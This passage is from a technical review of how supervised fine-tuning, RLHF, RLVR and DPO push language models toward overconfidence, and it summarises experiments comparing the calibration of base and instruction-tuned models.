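Reinforcement learning replaces the scoring rule. Suppose that the reward is perfectly honest: 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A model that answers A with probability $p$ on the 60/40 questions earns on average

$$J(p) = 0.6p + 0.4(1-p) = 0.4 + 0.2p$$

Expected reward is linear in $p$ and highest at $p = 1$. A calibrated model that samples its answers has an expected reward of 0.52, because it picks B 40% of the time and B is usually wrong. Always answering A raises this to 0.6. Similarly, someone betting on a coin that lands heads 60% of the time should bet on heads every time, even though they aren't certain it will land heads. In reinforcement learning, the model is a policy, a rule for picking actions, and its probabilities come to reflect which action earns the most reward instead of estimating how often the answer is right.

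Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) point out in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* that if one response has the highest reward, the policy that maximizes expected reward gives it all the probability. If several responses tie, the policy puts probability only on those. Better rewards or wider exploration don't prevent this, because the optimal policy would still concentrate this way with a perfect reward and after trying every response.

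Under RLVR, any mixture of correct responses earns the full reward, so a model could spread its probability over a hundred different correct proofs of a theorem without lowering its reward. Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) therefore make too strong a claim in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* when they say that every optimal policy puts all its probability on a single response. *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026) likewise counts a shift of probability from wrong responses to right ones as successful learning, and uses "collapse" only for a loss of variety among the right ones. That distinction disappears for questions with lettered options, because only one answer is right and the optimal policy gives it a probability of one.

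RLVR approaches that optimum much as fine-tuning does. GRPO, a common RLVR algorithm, samples a group of responses to each prompt. Each response's advantage is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. In *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025) derive how this advantage changes the logits. If we ignore GRPO's correction for stale samples, a token sampled with probability $\pi$ in a response with advantage $\hat A$ has its logit pushed by $(1-\pi)\hat A$, and every other token $v$ has its logit pushed by $-\pi_v\hat A$. A response with above-average reward therefore raises the logits of the tokens it contains and lowers those of the alternatives. Likely tokens gain most often because they are sampled most often. Jin and colleagues conclude that tokens with positive advantages are the main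 cause of the falling entropy they measured.

The factor $1-\pi$ slows the process as $\pi$ approaches one, just as in fine-tuning. GRPO also slows because every advantage is zero when all the responses in a group earn the same reward, so the model learns nothing from that prompt. At an answer probability of 0.999, this happens with nearly every group.

The argument so far covers only questions in the training set. Ma and colleagues extend it to new questions by pointing out that logits vary smoothly with the input, so a very large gap on one question carries over to similar ones. But changing one digit in a problem can completely change the correct answer, so the model can remain confident in an answer that is now wrong. This explains how confident errors can arise, but not how common they will be.

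They also prove that the gradients for accuracy and calibration conflict whenever the model is overconfident, provided its confidence is positively correlated with being right. In the 60/40 example, a model at $p = 0.8$ gains reward by raising $p$ but improves its calibration by lowering it.

### What the KL penalty changes

Written out for one prompt, the RLHF objective, with its penalty for moving away from the reference model, is

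$$\sum_y \pi(y)\,r(y) - \beta\sum_y \pi(y)\ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}$$

with the constraint that the probabilities sum to one. Adding a Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$ for the constraint and setting the derivative with respect to each $\pi(y)$ to zero gives

$$r(y) - \beta\left(\ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)} + 1\right) + \lambda = 0$$

Solving for $\pi(y)$, and collecting everything that is the same for all responses into a constant $Z$, gives

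$$\pi(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

*EXACT* (2026), which sets out this derivation, adds that the maximum is unique because the objective is strictly concave. The formula is the same for RLHF and RLVR, as *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) notes, and only the source of the reward differs. It is easiest to read as a statement about logit gaps:

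$$d = d_{\mathrm{ref}} + \frac{r_A - r_B}{\beta}$$

Training adds the difference in reward, divided by $\beta$, to whatever gap the reference model had. On the 60/40 questions, A earns 0.6 on average and B earns 0.4. If the reference model is calibrated, its gap is 0.41, and the optimum looks like this:

| β | Logit gap | Probability of A | Right answers when sampling | Average log loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
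| Reference model | 0.41 | 0.60 | 52.0% | 0.67 |
| 1 | 0.61 | 0.65 | 52.9% | 0.68 |
| 0.1 | 2.41 | 0.92 | 58.3% | 1.05 |
| 0.02 | 10.4 | 0.99997 | 60.0% | 4.16 |
| 0.01 | 20.4 | 1.0 in float32 | 60.0% | 8.16 |

In every row, A is right 60% of the time. Lowering $\beta$ from 0.1 to 0.01 raises accuracy by less than two percentage points, but it raises confidence from 0.92 to a value that a program reports as exactly 1.0. If the model's probabilities go through bfloat16, the reported confidence would reach 1.0 at about $\beta = 0.034$. As before, the stored entropy is harder to bring to zero, because B still has a probability of about $1.4\times10^{-9}$ at $\beta = 0.01$. That probability would become zero in float32 only at a $\beta$ of 0.0023 or less.

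*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that with a KL penalty the optimal policy gives every option some probability, as long as the reference model does, and concludes that the penalty prevents collapse. The proof is correct, but the distribution in the last row of the table also gives every option some probability, so this condition doesn't rule out extreme confidence. *Rate or Fate?* (2026), which models RLVR with an unreliable checker, similarly finds that any positive $\beta$ leads to a stable point strictly between zero and one, where training without the penalty would end at one extreme or the other. That point can still be within one part in 700 million of an extreme. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a better account, in which the reward objective creates the pressure toward collapse, and the penalty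 only opposes it and needs careful tuning.

The value of $\beta$ means little without the scale of the rewards, because doubling every reward has the same effect as halving $\beta$. Learned rewards can have a different scale from the correctness reward. In the standard Bradley–Terry model of preferences, the chance that people prefer A to B is $1/(1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)})$. If well-informed raters prefer A on 60% of the questions, the learned rewards differ by 0.41, twice the difference under the correctness reward. At $\beta = 0.1$ the policy then gives A a probability of 0.989. *RLVF* (2024) shows that $1/\beta$ acts as an exponent in cases like this one, so the raters' odds of 1.5 to 1 are raised to the tenth power and become 58 to 1.

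DPO inherits the problem and also shares one with fine-tuning. For two one-token answers, its loss on a single comparison is $\ln(1+e^{-\beta(d-d_{\mathrm{ref}})})$, which has the same shape as the fine-tuning loss and keeps falling as the gap $d$ grows, whatever the value of $\beta$. Only conflicting comparisons on prompts that the model can't distinguish keep the gap finite. This may partly explain why, when Nakkiran and colleagues compared three models built on Mistral 7B, the one with DPO was much worse calibrated than the base model or the one that stopped after SFT.

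A reward for correctness also discourages abstaining. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) repeats the point that most benchmarks give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer, so guessing is always at least as good. Suppose the reference model says "I don't know" half of the time on the 60/40 questions and otherwise answers as before. According to the formula, at $\beta = 0.1$ the share of "I don't know" falls from 50% to 0.4%.

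Korbak and colleagues read the same formula as Bayesian inference, with the reference model as the prior and $e^{r/\beta}$ as the evidence. The result is badly calibrated for correctness because the update treats reward as evidence. At $\beta = 0.1$, the update multiplies the odds on A by $e^2$, or 7.4, without adding any information about which questions have A as the answer. The resulting distribution is a sensible belief about which response a high-reward policy would produce, but it does not give the probability that the response is correct.

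### Whether the ranking survives

None of this implies that confidence stops separating right answers from wrong ones. Add a second set of questions on which A is right 90% of the time. In general, if A is right with frequency $q$ and the reference model is calibrated, the optimum under a correctness reward has a gap of

$$d = \ln\frac{q}{1-q} + \frac{2q-1}{\beta}$$

which always increases with $q$. At $\beta = 0.01$ the gap is 20 on the 60% questions and 82 on the 90% questions. Both probabilities print as 1.0, but the raw gaps rank the two sets correctly. For $q$ near one half, the formula is also close to multiplying all the reference model's logits by $1 + 1/(2\beta)$, which a temperature of that size would undo. That may be why a single temperature of 2.5, equivalent here to a $\beta$ of about a third, was enough to repair an early RLHF model that Kadavath and colleagues tested.

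In this simple setting, the questions keep their order even without a penalty. The gap grows like $\ln((2q-1)t)$, so it stays larger for the 90% questions than for the 60% questions by about $\ln 4$, or 1.4, however long training lasts.

The order breaks down when the reward depends on something other than correctness. Suppose a reward model's scores don't track correctness on these questions, and it scores the two options 0.05 apart because of style. At $\beta = 0.01$ this moves the gap by 5. In the base model, the gaps for the two sets differed by only 1.8, so style now determines which answers look most certain. Memorization can also destroy the order. Once the model can tell the training questions apart, each has one answer that always earns 1, and the training signal no longer reflects the 60% or the 90%.

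### Treating generated text as evidence

The post *instruction tuning and autoregressive distribution shift* proposes a different cause, based on what the model does with its own output. During training, every token comes from outside the model and can carry new information. In the post's example, a physics professor writes that the Neural Pseudospectral Method is the state of the art in an obscure field. A reader who has never heard of the method can still infer that it probably is, and that the professor will go on treating it as the standard. Models learn to make such inferences because they help predict the rest of a document.

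The same inference fails when a model generates the text itself. The text depends only on the prompt, the weights and random numbers, so a "fact" the model guessed adds no information about the world. Chat training may make this worse because it steers the model toward writing like an ideal expert, and experts' statements deserve the most trust.

A rough calculation shows the size of the possible error. Suppose that a model gives A a probability of 0.6 and then reads "the answer is A" in a document by an expert who is right 95% of the time. Its probability for A should rise to

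$$\frac{0.6\times0.95}{0.6\times0.95+0.4\times0.05} \approx 0.97$$

If the model itself had sampled the sentence, the correct probability would still be 0.6. A model that treats the two cases alike will assign 97% probability to a guess.

This account can't explain saturation on a letter that comes directly after the chat template's opening marker, because the model hasn't generated anything yet. It could explain high confidence late in a long answer, high verbalized confidence, or a tendency not to retract earlier claims. The post offers it as one of several causes. Another is that people who write training examples usually only have to find out what is true, but they would have to find out what the model knows to write a good "I don't know".

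Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense describe earlier experiments in which instruction-tuned models were much more confident in an answer presented as their own output than in the same answer from the user. This result is consistent with the post's explanation, but also with the simpler explanation that assistants in training conversations rarely contradict themselves. A better test would place the same wrong answer in the assistant's turn, in the user's turn and in a quotation from a named expert, and measure the model's confidence in each version before and after each stage of tuning. If the post is right, tuning should raise the model's confidence in the assistant's version toward its confidence in the expert's version, and the increase should be largest for claims on which the model's own samples are inconsistent.

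Readers of the post pointed to o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, as a possible counterexample. In a published transcript, o1 begins a sentence that needs a fact it hasn't worked out, stops, and goes back to derive it. Training on checked answers penalizes a model for building on its own bad guesses, so the effect may be weaker in reasoning models. Written reasoning also complicates the premise because writing can bring out information the model would otherwise have failed to use, according to a footnote in the post itself.

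### Answers that follow written reasoning

When the final letter only repeats what a reasoning model has already written, its probability can be near one without any overconfidence. If $R$ is the written reasoning, the model's overall probability for answer A to question $x$ is an average over everything it might have written:

$$p(A \mid x) = \sum_R p(R \mid x)\,p(A \mid x, R)$$

Suppose that 60% of the reasoning chains favor A and 40% favor B, and that the model always gives the letter its chain favors a probability of 0.999. That probability is the same whichever letter the chain favors, but the model's overall probability for A is 0.6. The answer has 0.97 bits of entropy overall, of which only 0.01 bits remain at the final letter, and the choice of reasoning chain accounts for the rest.

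Nakkiran and colleagues found signs of such a spread in base models that reasoned in writing about school mathematics. When they sampled 50 chains of reasoning, the most common answer was almost always right but often had only a small majority or none, so the models were underconfident when measured across chains. This is consistent with their theory, which doesn't guarantee calibration when the model can't predict its answer before reasoning.

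Two experiments would show whether the model is copying its answer letter from the end of its reasoning. One is to change the conclusion in the last line and see whether the letter changes with it, even when the earlier steps support the original answer. The other is to sample many chains of reasoning for each question. If the chains reach different answers but each letter still has a probability of 0.999, copying explains the high probability. If the chains for each question agree but are often wrong, the model has become overconfident in its reasoning too, as the reward argument predicts.

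### From an optimum to a particular model

The reward formulas describe the best possible policy, which training doesn't reach in practice. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that PPO, the classic RLHF algorithm, only approximates the KL optimum by sampling responses and making small updates. The resulting policy can also have less variety than the optimum. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained toy models, which predict each token from the previous one, with a reward for valid sequences and a KL penalty. For all eight base models, the share of valid sequences approached one and the entropy fell toward zero, even though there were models of the same type much closer to the target distribution. When a model can't represent the optimum, the formula may understate how much training sharpens the distribution.

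The formula is also too flexible to explain a model after the fact. Rearranging it gives $r_A - r_B = \beta(d - d_{\mathrm{ref}})$, so any pair of base and tuned models fits it for some reward. A gap that grew from 0.4 to 20.4 could come from a reward that accurately scores correctness with a $\beta$ of 0.01, or from a reward model that scores the answers two points apart with a $\beta$ of 0.1. Repeated fine-tuning passes with no reward could in principle produce it as well. Developers of commercial models seldom publish the values needed to distinguish these explanations. Checkpoints saved after each training stage are more informative, because they show where the gap widened and whether the order of the answers changed at the same time.

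## Comparisons of base and instruction-tuned models

Few developers publish a checkpoint from every training stage, but many release both a base model and the chat model built from it, so researchers can give both the same questions and compare their confidence with their accuracy. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (OpenAI, 2023) contains the best-known early comparison. On part of the MMLU exam, GPT-4 had an ECE of 0.007 before post-training and 0.074 after it. OpenAI didn't publish either model's weights, so outsiders couldn't find out whether the training or the chat format caused the increase.

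### Separating the tuning from the chat template

Researchers can test the effects of tuning and the chat template separately on open models, because these can be run without their templates. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) did this in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, using six pairs of base and tuned models on MMLU. They ran each base model with a plain prompt, the tuned model with the same prompt, and the tuned model with its chat template. The plain prompt gives the question and four lettered options and ends with "Answer:". The template version puts the question in the user's turn and begins the assistant's turn with "Answer:", so the model can't open with "Sure" or "The answer is". In all three conditions, the confidence is the probability of the letter that comes next.

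| Model | ECE, base | ECE, tuned, plain prompt | ECE, tuned, template | Accuracy, tuned, template | Last two columns added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.066 | 0.118 | 0.167 | 0.691 | 0.86 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.057 | 0.080 | 0.109 | 0.793 | 0.90 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.043 | 0.240 | 0.242 | 0.730 | 0.97 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.040 | 0.113 | 0.137 | 0.832 | 0.97 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.062 | 0.384 | 0.421 | 0.581 | 1.00 |
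| Gemma 3 27B | 0.103 | 0.223 | 0.245 | 0.745 | 0.99 |

On average, tuning raised the ECE by 13.1 percentage points and the template raised it by another 2.7. Accuracy also rose, by 3.7 points with tuning and another 1.1 with the template. The effects on ECE varied widely between models. Tuning added 32 points to the ECE of Gemma 3 4B but only 2 to that of Llama 3.1 70B. The template raised the ECE of Llama 3.1 8B about as much as tuning did, but hardly raised that of Qwen3 4B. The instruction at the top of the prompt differs slightly between the plain and template versions, so the 2.7-point increase may be partly due to the wording.

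The last column gives a rough idea of how confident the tuned models were. If a model is overconfident at every level, its ECE equals its mean confidence minus its accuracy, so adding the accuracy back gives the mean confidence. By this estimate, Gemma 3 4B had a mean confidence of about 1 while getting 42% of the questions wrong. Both Qwen models and Gemma 3 27B were at 0.97 or above. (The sum for Gemma 3 4B is really 1.003, which is possible if the model was underconfident on a handful of answers.)

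This estimate works only if the ECE covers just the chosen answer. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues write that they used the probabilities of all four options, but the Brier score they report for Gemma 3 4B, 0.416, is too high for that. If a model always gave its chosen letter a probability of 1, each wrong answer would produce two errors of size 1 among the four options, one on the chosen letter and one on the right letter, so the Brier score would be half the error rate, or 0.21. Even with the worst possible probabilities, it couldn't exceed 0.36 at this accuracy. Scoring only the chosen letter, again with a probability of 1, would give the whole error rate, 0.419, so they probably scored only that letter.

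The test also seems to have been small. The paper doesn't state the number of questions, but 15 of its 18 accuracies are multiples of 1/285, which would fit five questions from each of MMLU's 57 subjects. With so few questions, even a perfectly calibrated model would have an ECE of roughly 0.05 by chance, so the base models may be better calibrated than they appear. The increases for the Gemma and Qwen models are much too large to be noise. The effect of the template is less certain, although it went in the same direction in all six pairs.

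These numbers don't show whether the answers kept their order by confidence, because Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues grouped confidences into ten equal-width bins, so 0.91 and 0.99999 fall in the same bin. An AUROC for each of the three conditions would show whether they did, but the paper doesn't include one.

### The same answer as the model's own and as the user's

Asking the models about their confidence didn't avoid the problem. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues asked each model how likely each of the four options was to be right, one option at a time, using P(True), a percentage, and a seven-step scale from "very low" to "very high". The average ECE was higher for the tuned models with their template than for the base models, rising from 0.10 to 0.29 with P(True), from 0.39 to 0.61 with percentages, and from 0.34 to 0.50 with the verbal scale. Only one option in four is right, so a model that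 gave every option 100% confidence would have an ECE of 0.75. Gemma 3 4B reached 0.71 with percentages.

They then tested whether a tuned model gives an answer higher confidence when the template marks it as the model's own. In one version of the prompt, the assistant's turn contains the answer, and the user then asks how confident the model is in it. In the other, a single user message contains the question, the answer and the request for the model's confidence. The researchers supplied the answer in both versions and again went through all four letters, so the model would not have chosen most of the answers marked as its own.

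All six models were more confident in the assistant's answers than in the user's with all three methods. The average difference was 15.8 points for P(True), 18.1 for percentages and 26.8 for the verbal scale. Individual differences ranged from 1.5 points for Llama 3.1 70B's percentages to 46 points for Qwen3 30B on the verbal scale. The confidences for the four options of a question should add up to 100%. Depending on the method, they added up to an average of 135% to 243% for the user's answers and 198% to 315% for the assistant's.

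The same thing happened with GPT-5.2, a commercial OpenAI model, with differences of 8 to 22 points. It also happened, on average, with school mathematics problems, TruthfulQA and MMLU questions without visible options, though some larger models showed almost no difference on mathematics.

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues call this an ownership bias. Sycophancy, the tendency of chat models to agree with the user, would instead favor the user's answers. They suggest that a model treats having given an answer as a sign that it was confident in it. This is close to the theory that chat models wrongly treat their own text as evidence. The experiment can't distinguish that theory from a simple tendency to stay consistent, because it has no version in which a third party gives the answer and it doesn't test the base models.

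Another problem is that, for percentages and the verbal scale, one prompt uses "your answer" and the other "the answer", and the assistant's version has more turns. The word "your" could explain some of the difference in results, which would be easy to check by using "the answer" in both prompts.

Whatever its cause, besides inflating confidence, the bias may make it harder to rank right answers above wrong ones. Some wrong answers had a confidence near zero when presented as the user's but up to 60% when presented as the assistant's. If right answers gain less confidence because they started high, wrong ones will catch up with them. This is a reason to consider the paper's proposed fix, which is to present the model's answer as the user's before asking about it.

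However, the bias can't explain the 2.7 points that the template added in the first experiment, because the researchers measured the probability of the model's letter before the model had given any answer.

### Whether the damage depends on the measurement

Oh and Hwang (2024), in *Does Alignment Tuning Really Break LLMs' Internal Confidence?*, compared seven earlier pairs, including Llama 3, Mistral and OLMo models, on five sets of multiple-choice questions. They measured confidence in three ways. The first adds up the model's scores for all the tokens in an option's text. The second uses only the lowest of those scores, because options such as "2.2x10^11 kg" and "2.2x10^14 kg" share nearly all their text. The third uses the option's letter, as in the MMLU tests above.

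With the summed scores, tuning didn't always raise the ECE. It fell for OLMo-7B and a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model on HellaSwag, and for Llama 3 8B on the humanities questions in MMLU. Oh and Hwang then used the static calibration error (SCE), which accounts for the probabilities of all the options instead of just the chosen one. The SCE rose or barely changed. With the lowest token score, even the SCE fell in a few cases, such as by about 6% for Mistral 7B on HellaSwag and PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning. With letters and the SCE, tuning made calibration worse for every model on every task.

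Oh and Hwang describe this last combination as the strictest test and conclude that tuning consistently harms calibration. This somewhat overstates the support for the hypothesis, since they chose to focus on the SCE after seeing that it rose consistently. But the result for letters is still useful, because many systems use letter probabilities to decide whether to answer. The order of the models was also nearly the same across tasks, with OLMo-7B always having the largest relative increase and Qwen2-72B the smallest. Oh and Hwang attribute this to differences in the tuning data and algorithms, since the models have similar architectures.

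### Fitted temperatures for Gemma 4 and Qwen3.5

A more recent comparison covers practical decisions, such as which team should handle a support ticket. In *Releasing the Inner Jev*, Geuter, Cheng and Alvarez-Melis (2026) tested whether ordinary open models can match Jev, a commercial model that returns a probability for each option instead of writing text. They applied the softmax to the logits of the option letters alone. For three pairs of base and tuned models, they gave both versions the same plain prompt and measured how far mean confidence exceeded accuracy on 2,352 questions. They also fitted separate temperatures for multiple-choice, yes-or-no and rating-scale questions.

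| Model | Version | Confidence minus accuracy | Fitted temperatures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | Base | −1.6 points | 0.60 to 0.81 |
| Gemma 4 31B | Tuned | +14.7 points | 4.24 to 5.96 |
| Gemma 4 12B | Base | +1.3 points | 0.63 to 1.25 |
| Gemma 4 12B | Tuned | +23.4 points | 2.73 to 3.84 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | Base | +10.2 points | 0.98 to 1.13 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | Tuned | +0.8 points | 0.66 to 0.85 |

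A temperature of 6 means the logit gaps were about six times too large. With two options, a gap of 12 gives a probability of 0.999994, and dividing the gap by six lowers the probability to 0.88. Under the previous section's simplified reward formula, which rewards only correct answers, this corresponds to a KL weight $\beta$ of 0.1. The tuned Gemma models needed even higher temperatures with their own chat prompt, up to 7.24 for the larger one.

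Gemma 4 limits saturation by squeezing its logits into the range from −30 to 30, so the gap between two logits can never reach 60. Gaps within that limit can easily produce a probability of exactly 1.0 in float32, but an entropy of exactly zero takes a gap of at least 87. If a program using float32 reports zero entropy for Gemma 4, something other than the softmax must have removed the competing tokens or rounded the result.

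Qwen3.5-4B seems to show the opposite pattern, with an overconfident base model and a well-calibrated tuned one, but there is reason to doubt this. With the plain prompt, the tuned Qwen model put only 30.1% of its next-token probability on the option letters, compared with about 70% or more for the tuned Gemma models. The softmax over the letters alone hides this difference. The plain prompt evidently didn't lead the tuned Qwen model to answer with a letter, so its calibration on those letters is weak evidence of its calibration in normal use.

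With its own chat prompt, the same instruction-tuned model put 99.9% of its probability on the answer letters, and its fitted temperatures were 1.38 for multiple choice and 1.31 for yes-or-no questions. With a plain prompt, the base model's fitted temperature was 1.13 for both. Tuning therefore appears to have made Qwen3.5-4B slightly more overconfident when each version gets a suitable prompt.

The other reason is that Geuter and colleagues fitted the temperatures on held-out questions but measured the confidence gaps on the main test. This is probably why the base Qwen model was overconfident by 10 points on the main test but needed almost no correction on the held-out questions. Tuning seems to have harmed calibration much less in this Qwen model than in the Gemma models. That isn't true of the whole Qwen family, since the ECE of Qwen3 4B rose from 0.04 to 0.24 in the MMLU tests.

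No single prompt allows a fair comparison between a base model and its tuned version. When Geuter and colleagues gave the base version of Gemma 4 31B the chat prompt, it put 0.13% of its probability on the option letters and nearly all the rest on words that continued the template's unfamiliar markers. Giving each model its own prompt mixes the effect of the prompt with that of the training. Running the tuned model with both prompts, as in the MMLU experiment, at least shows how much the prompt matters.

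### Questions whose right answer is a distribution

A probability of 0.999 on an exam question might be justified if the model has learned the answer. Researchers can rule out this explanation by asking about chance events with known probabilities. *Language Model Probabilities are Not Calibrated in Numeric Contexts* (Lovering, Krumdick et al., 2024) uses sentences such as one about a boy who reaches blindly into a bag of 98 blue and 99 red marbles and grabs one. The next word should be "red" with a probability of 50.3%, but GPT-4o gave it 99.7%.

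Eight open base models and their chat versions were tested on about 200,000 problems with known correct distributions. Some problems involved colored marbles, some were short stories about things like which tree lightning struck, and some involved picking a random number from a given range. The correct distributions had average entropies of 0.81, 0.81 and 2.27 bits, respectively. The chat versions' entropy was lower than the base models' by an average of 0.50, 0.36 and 1.19 bits, which left the chat versions with about half the correct entropy (47%, 42% and 55%).

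Adding the drops back gives the base models entropies of about 0.9, 0.7 and 2.5 bits, close to the correct values. This doesn't show that the base models used the numbers, because a model that ignores the marbles and gives each color 50% has an entropy of 1 bit, which is also close to 0.81. The base models also put only 30% to 54% of their probability on the two colors, and the rest on other continuations.

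Lovering and colleagues told the chat models, but not the base models, to match their probabilities to the numbers in the problem. This extra instruction should have helped the chat models, which makes their low entropy more striking. On the marble and story problems, none of the chat models did as well as a simple rule of always giving 70% to the more numerous option. Their preferences often did not depend on the numbers. When the prompt listed purple first and white second, GPT-4o mini favored purple in all 100 combinations of numbers, including the half in which there was more white. This kind of high confidence comes from the order of the words, so it can't help a system decide which answers to trust.

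Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, examined sampled answers instead of token probabilities. Social scientists sometimes simulate survey respondents by describing a person to a language model and asking how that person would answer. Jang and colleagues paired each of 20 opinion questions from Pew Research Center surveys with five such personas, and queried GPT-4o 50 times on each of the 100 pairs at a temperature of 1. The model gave the same answer every time for 57 pairs, and gave one answer in more than 90% of the calls for 80 pairs.

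The zero entropy in these 57 cells is that of the sampled answers, not of the token probabilities. An answer with a probability of 0.986, and so a token entropy of about 0.1 bits, has about an even chance of coming up 50 times in a row. Such answers may still be much too uniform, because each persona specifies only six traits, such as age, income and party, and real people who share all six often disagree.

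The study also includes direct measurements of GPT-4o's logits. When the prompt gave a distribution and asked for one draw from it, the gap between the logits of the top two options ranged from 3.75 to more than 16. At a gap of 14, the top option's probability rounds to 1.0000. Turning that gap into the 70/30 split that one of the prompts asked for would take a temperature of about 17, but OpenAI's service allows at most 2.

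GPT-4o has no public base version, so Jang and colleagues used three open pairs to study the effect of tuning. They gave each model five target distributions, including a fair coin and a uniform choice from 1 to 5, and drew 200 answers for each. They measured the total variation distance between the answers and the target, which is 0 for a perfect match and 1 for no overlap. With tuning, the average distance rose from 0.19 to 0.34 for Llama 3.1 8B, from 0.20 to 0.45 for Mistral 7B and from 0.20 to 0.54 for Qwen2.5 7B. All three base models also did badly on the two uneven five-way targets. Tuning helped in one case, reducing Llama's distance on a 70/30 choice from 0.15 to 0.02.

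A model can produce a collapsed distribution over answers and still have the underlying information. When Jang and colleagues asked GPT-4o to write out how the public would divide on 100 survey questions, the distance from the real results was 0.22, compared with 0.46 when they added up the answers of 100 simulated respondents. (It did even better on the artificial targets, but there the prompt already contained the distribution.) GPT-4o evidently had information about public disagreement that its individual answers didn't reflect. These surveys don't test whether the same is true of its uncertainty about facts.

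### Why a released pair can't identify the cause

A base model and its chat version differ by every tuning stage, so the rise in Gemma 3 4B's ECE could come from any one stage or from several together. Comparing model families doesn't help much, because developers also use different data, numbers of passes and reward scales.

Some comparisons can still rule out simple explanations. According to Jang and colleagues, Mistral describes its 7B chat model as the product of supervised fine-tuning without RLHF. Its answers also became much less varied, so RLHF can't be the only cause. Additional training isn't enough by itself either. Qwen2.5-Coder started from the same base as the Qwen chat model and went through trillions more tokens of ordinary pre-training. Its average distance from the targets was 0.17, slightly better than the base model's 0.20, while the chat model's was 0.54.

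Jang and colleagues also mixed the weights of base and tuned models in different proportions while keeping the prompt fixed. For Qwen2.5, the probability of the most likely answer rose from 0.59 in the base model to 0.95 when the weight change from tuning was scaled to 125% of its size in the released chat model. This is good evidence that the weight change reduces variety even when the prompt stays the same. But it combines every tuning stage, so scaling it can't separate their effects.

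Models with published intermediate checkpoints provide better evidence. The same study finds that variety falls at each successive stage of OLMo 2, a fully open model. But each stage starts from the result of the one before, so a small drop in variety at the last stage could mean either that the stage is harmless or that earlier stages left little variety to remove. Distinguishing these explanations requires training copies of the same model with a stage removed or changed.

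## Experiments that change the training

Two groups ran such experiments in 2023, both on LLaMA-7B, an early open base model from Meta. Later researchers changed the training targets, the reward, and which tokens the model learns from.

### Instruction data, length of training and LoRA

Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment*, fine-tuned LLaMA-7B on two sets of instructions, Alpaca and OpenAssistant. Alpaca's developers used GPT-3 to expand 175 human-written tasks into 52,000 synthetic examples. OpenAssistant comes from thousands of volunteers, and Zhu and colleagues took 11,000 single-turn English exchanges from it. They cut the two sets to the same size and trained for three passes through each. They compared full fine-tuning with LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which saves computing resources by freezing the original weights and training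 a small number of added ones. They measured the ECE on ordinary text, on names in Wikipedia sentences and on MMLU.

Full fine-tuning on Alpaca hurt calibration the most. OpenAssistant hurt it less, and after one pass the model was better calibrated on MMLU than the original LLaMA, though later passes reversed this. Nearly every model got worse with more passes, but with LoRA the change was slight, often about 0.001. This fits the prediction that fine-tuning causes the most overconfidence when it makes many passes over a narrow dataset.

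Zhu and colleagues suspect that Alpaca does more harm because its responses are so alike, and their map of the responses shows tighter clusters. They admit that this explanation is mostly intuition. The two datasets also differ in style and in who wrote them, and none of the runs varied diversity alone.

They then applied RLHF to the model that had made three passes through Alpaca, using a reward model trained on GPT-4's rankings of responses. The ECE hardly changed over three more passes, and they concluded that RLHF might do no further harm to a model that has already had instruction tuning. However, they used LoRA for the RLHF, and instruction tuning with LoRA had also done little harm. They didn't run RLHF without LoRA, so the stable ECE may be due more to LoRA than to RLHF.

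### Training the answer or only its format

A model that answers a lettered question has to settle both whether to begin with a letter and which letter to choose. He, Cui and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating Uncertainty Calibration of Aligned Language Models under the Multiple-Choice Setting*, separate the two by writing the probability of a response $y$ to a prompt $x$ as

$$p(y \mid x) = p(y \mid x, F)\;p(F \mid x)$$

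where $F$ is the format of the response. If the options look like "(A)", the probability of the opening bracket estimates $p(F \mid x)$, and the probability of the letter after it gives the other factor. A model might give the bracket 0.5 and then give B 0.8. Its probability for "(B" is only 0.4, although it is 80% confident in B once it has begun to answer with a letter.

To find out which factor causes overconfidence, He and colleagues trained LLaMA-7B on a trivial task, in which the question names an English word and the model picks the option that contains it. Before this training, the model got 70% right. They trained six versions with LoRA, each for 500 steps of one example. Three used SFT, with the loss on the bracket alone, the letter alone, or both. The other three used DPO, with pairs of responses that differed in format ("(A)" was preferred to "It's (A)"), in the letter, or in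 both. They then tested all six models on MMLU, which was not used in the training.

The two versions trained only on the format had accuracy, confidence and ECE close to those of the original model with worked examples in its prompt. All four versions trained on the choice of letter became overconfident, most of all the one trained with DPO on the letter alone. A few hundred word-matching questions were therefore enough to make the model overconfident on an exam covering subjects such as law and medicine. This is probably because every question in the word task has an obvious answer. The four letter-trained models got 99.95% to 100% of them right, so near-certainty was justified on that task, but the wide logit gaps carried over to questions where it wasn't justified.

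DPO on format alone raised accuracy on the word task to 95.8% and preserved calibration on MMLU, so a model can learn a task without becoming overconfident elsewhere. He et al. call their schemes a proof of concept because open-ended answers have no bracket separating the format from the content.

### Label smoothing

Another approach is to keep the training data and change the target. In ordinary SFT the target is a probability of 1 for the token in the data and 0 for every other token. Label smoothing takes a small share $\epsilon$ of the probability and spreads it evenly over all $K$ tokens, so that the target for token $k$ becomes

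$$q_k = (1-\epsilon)\,\mathbb{1}[k=y] + \frac{\epsilon}{K}$$

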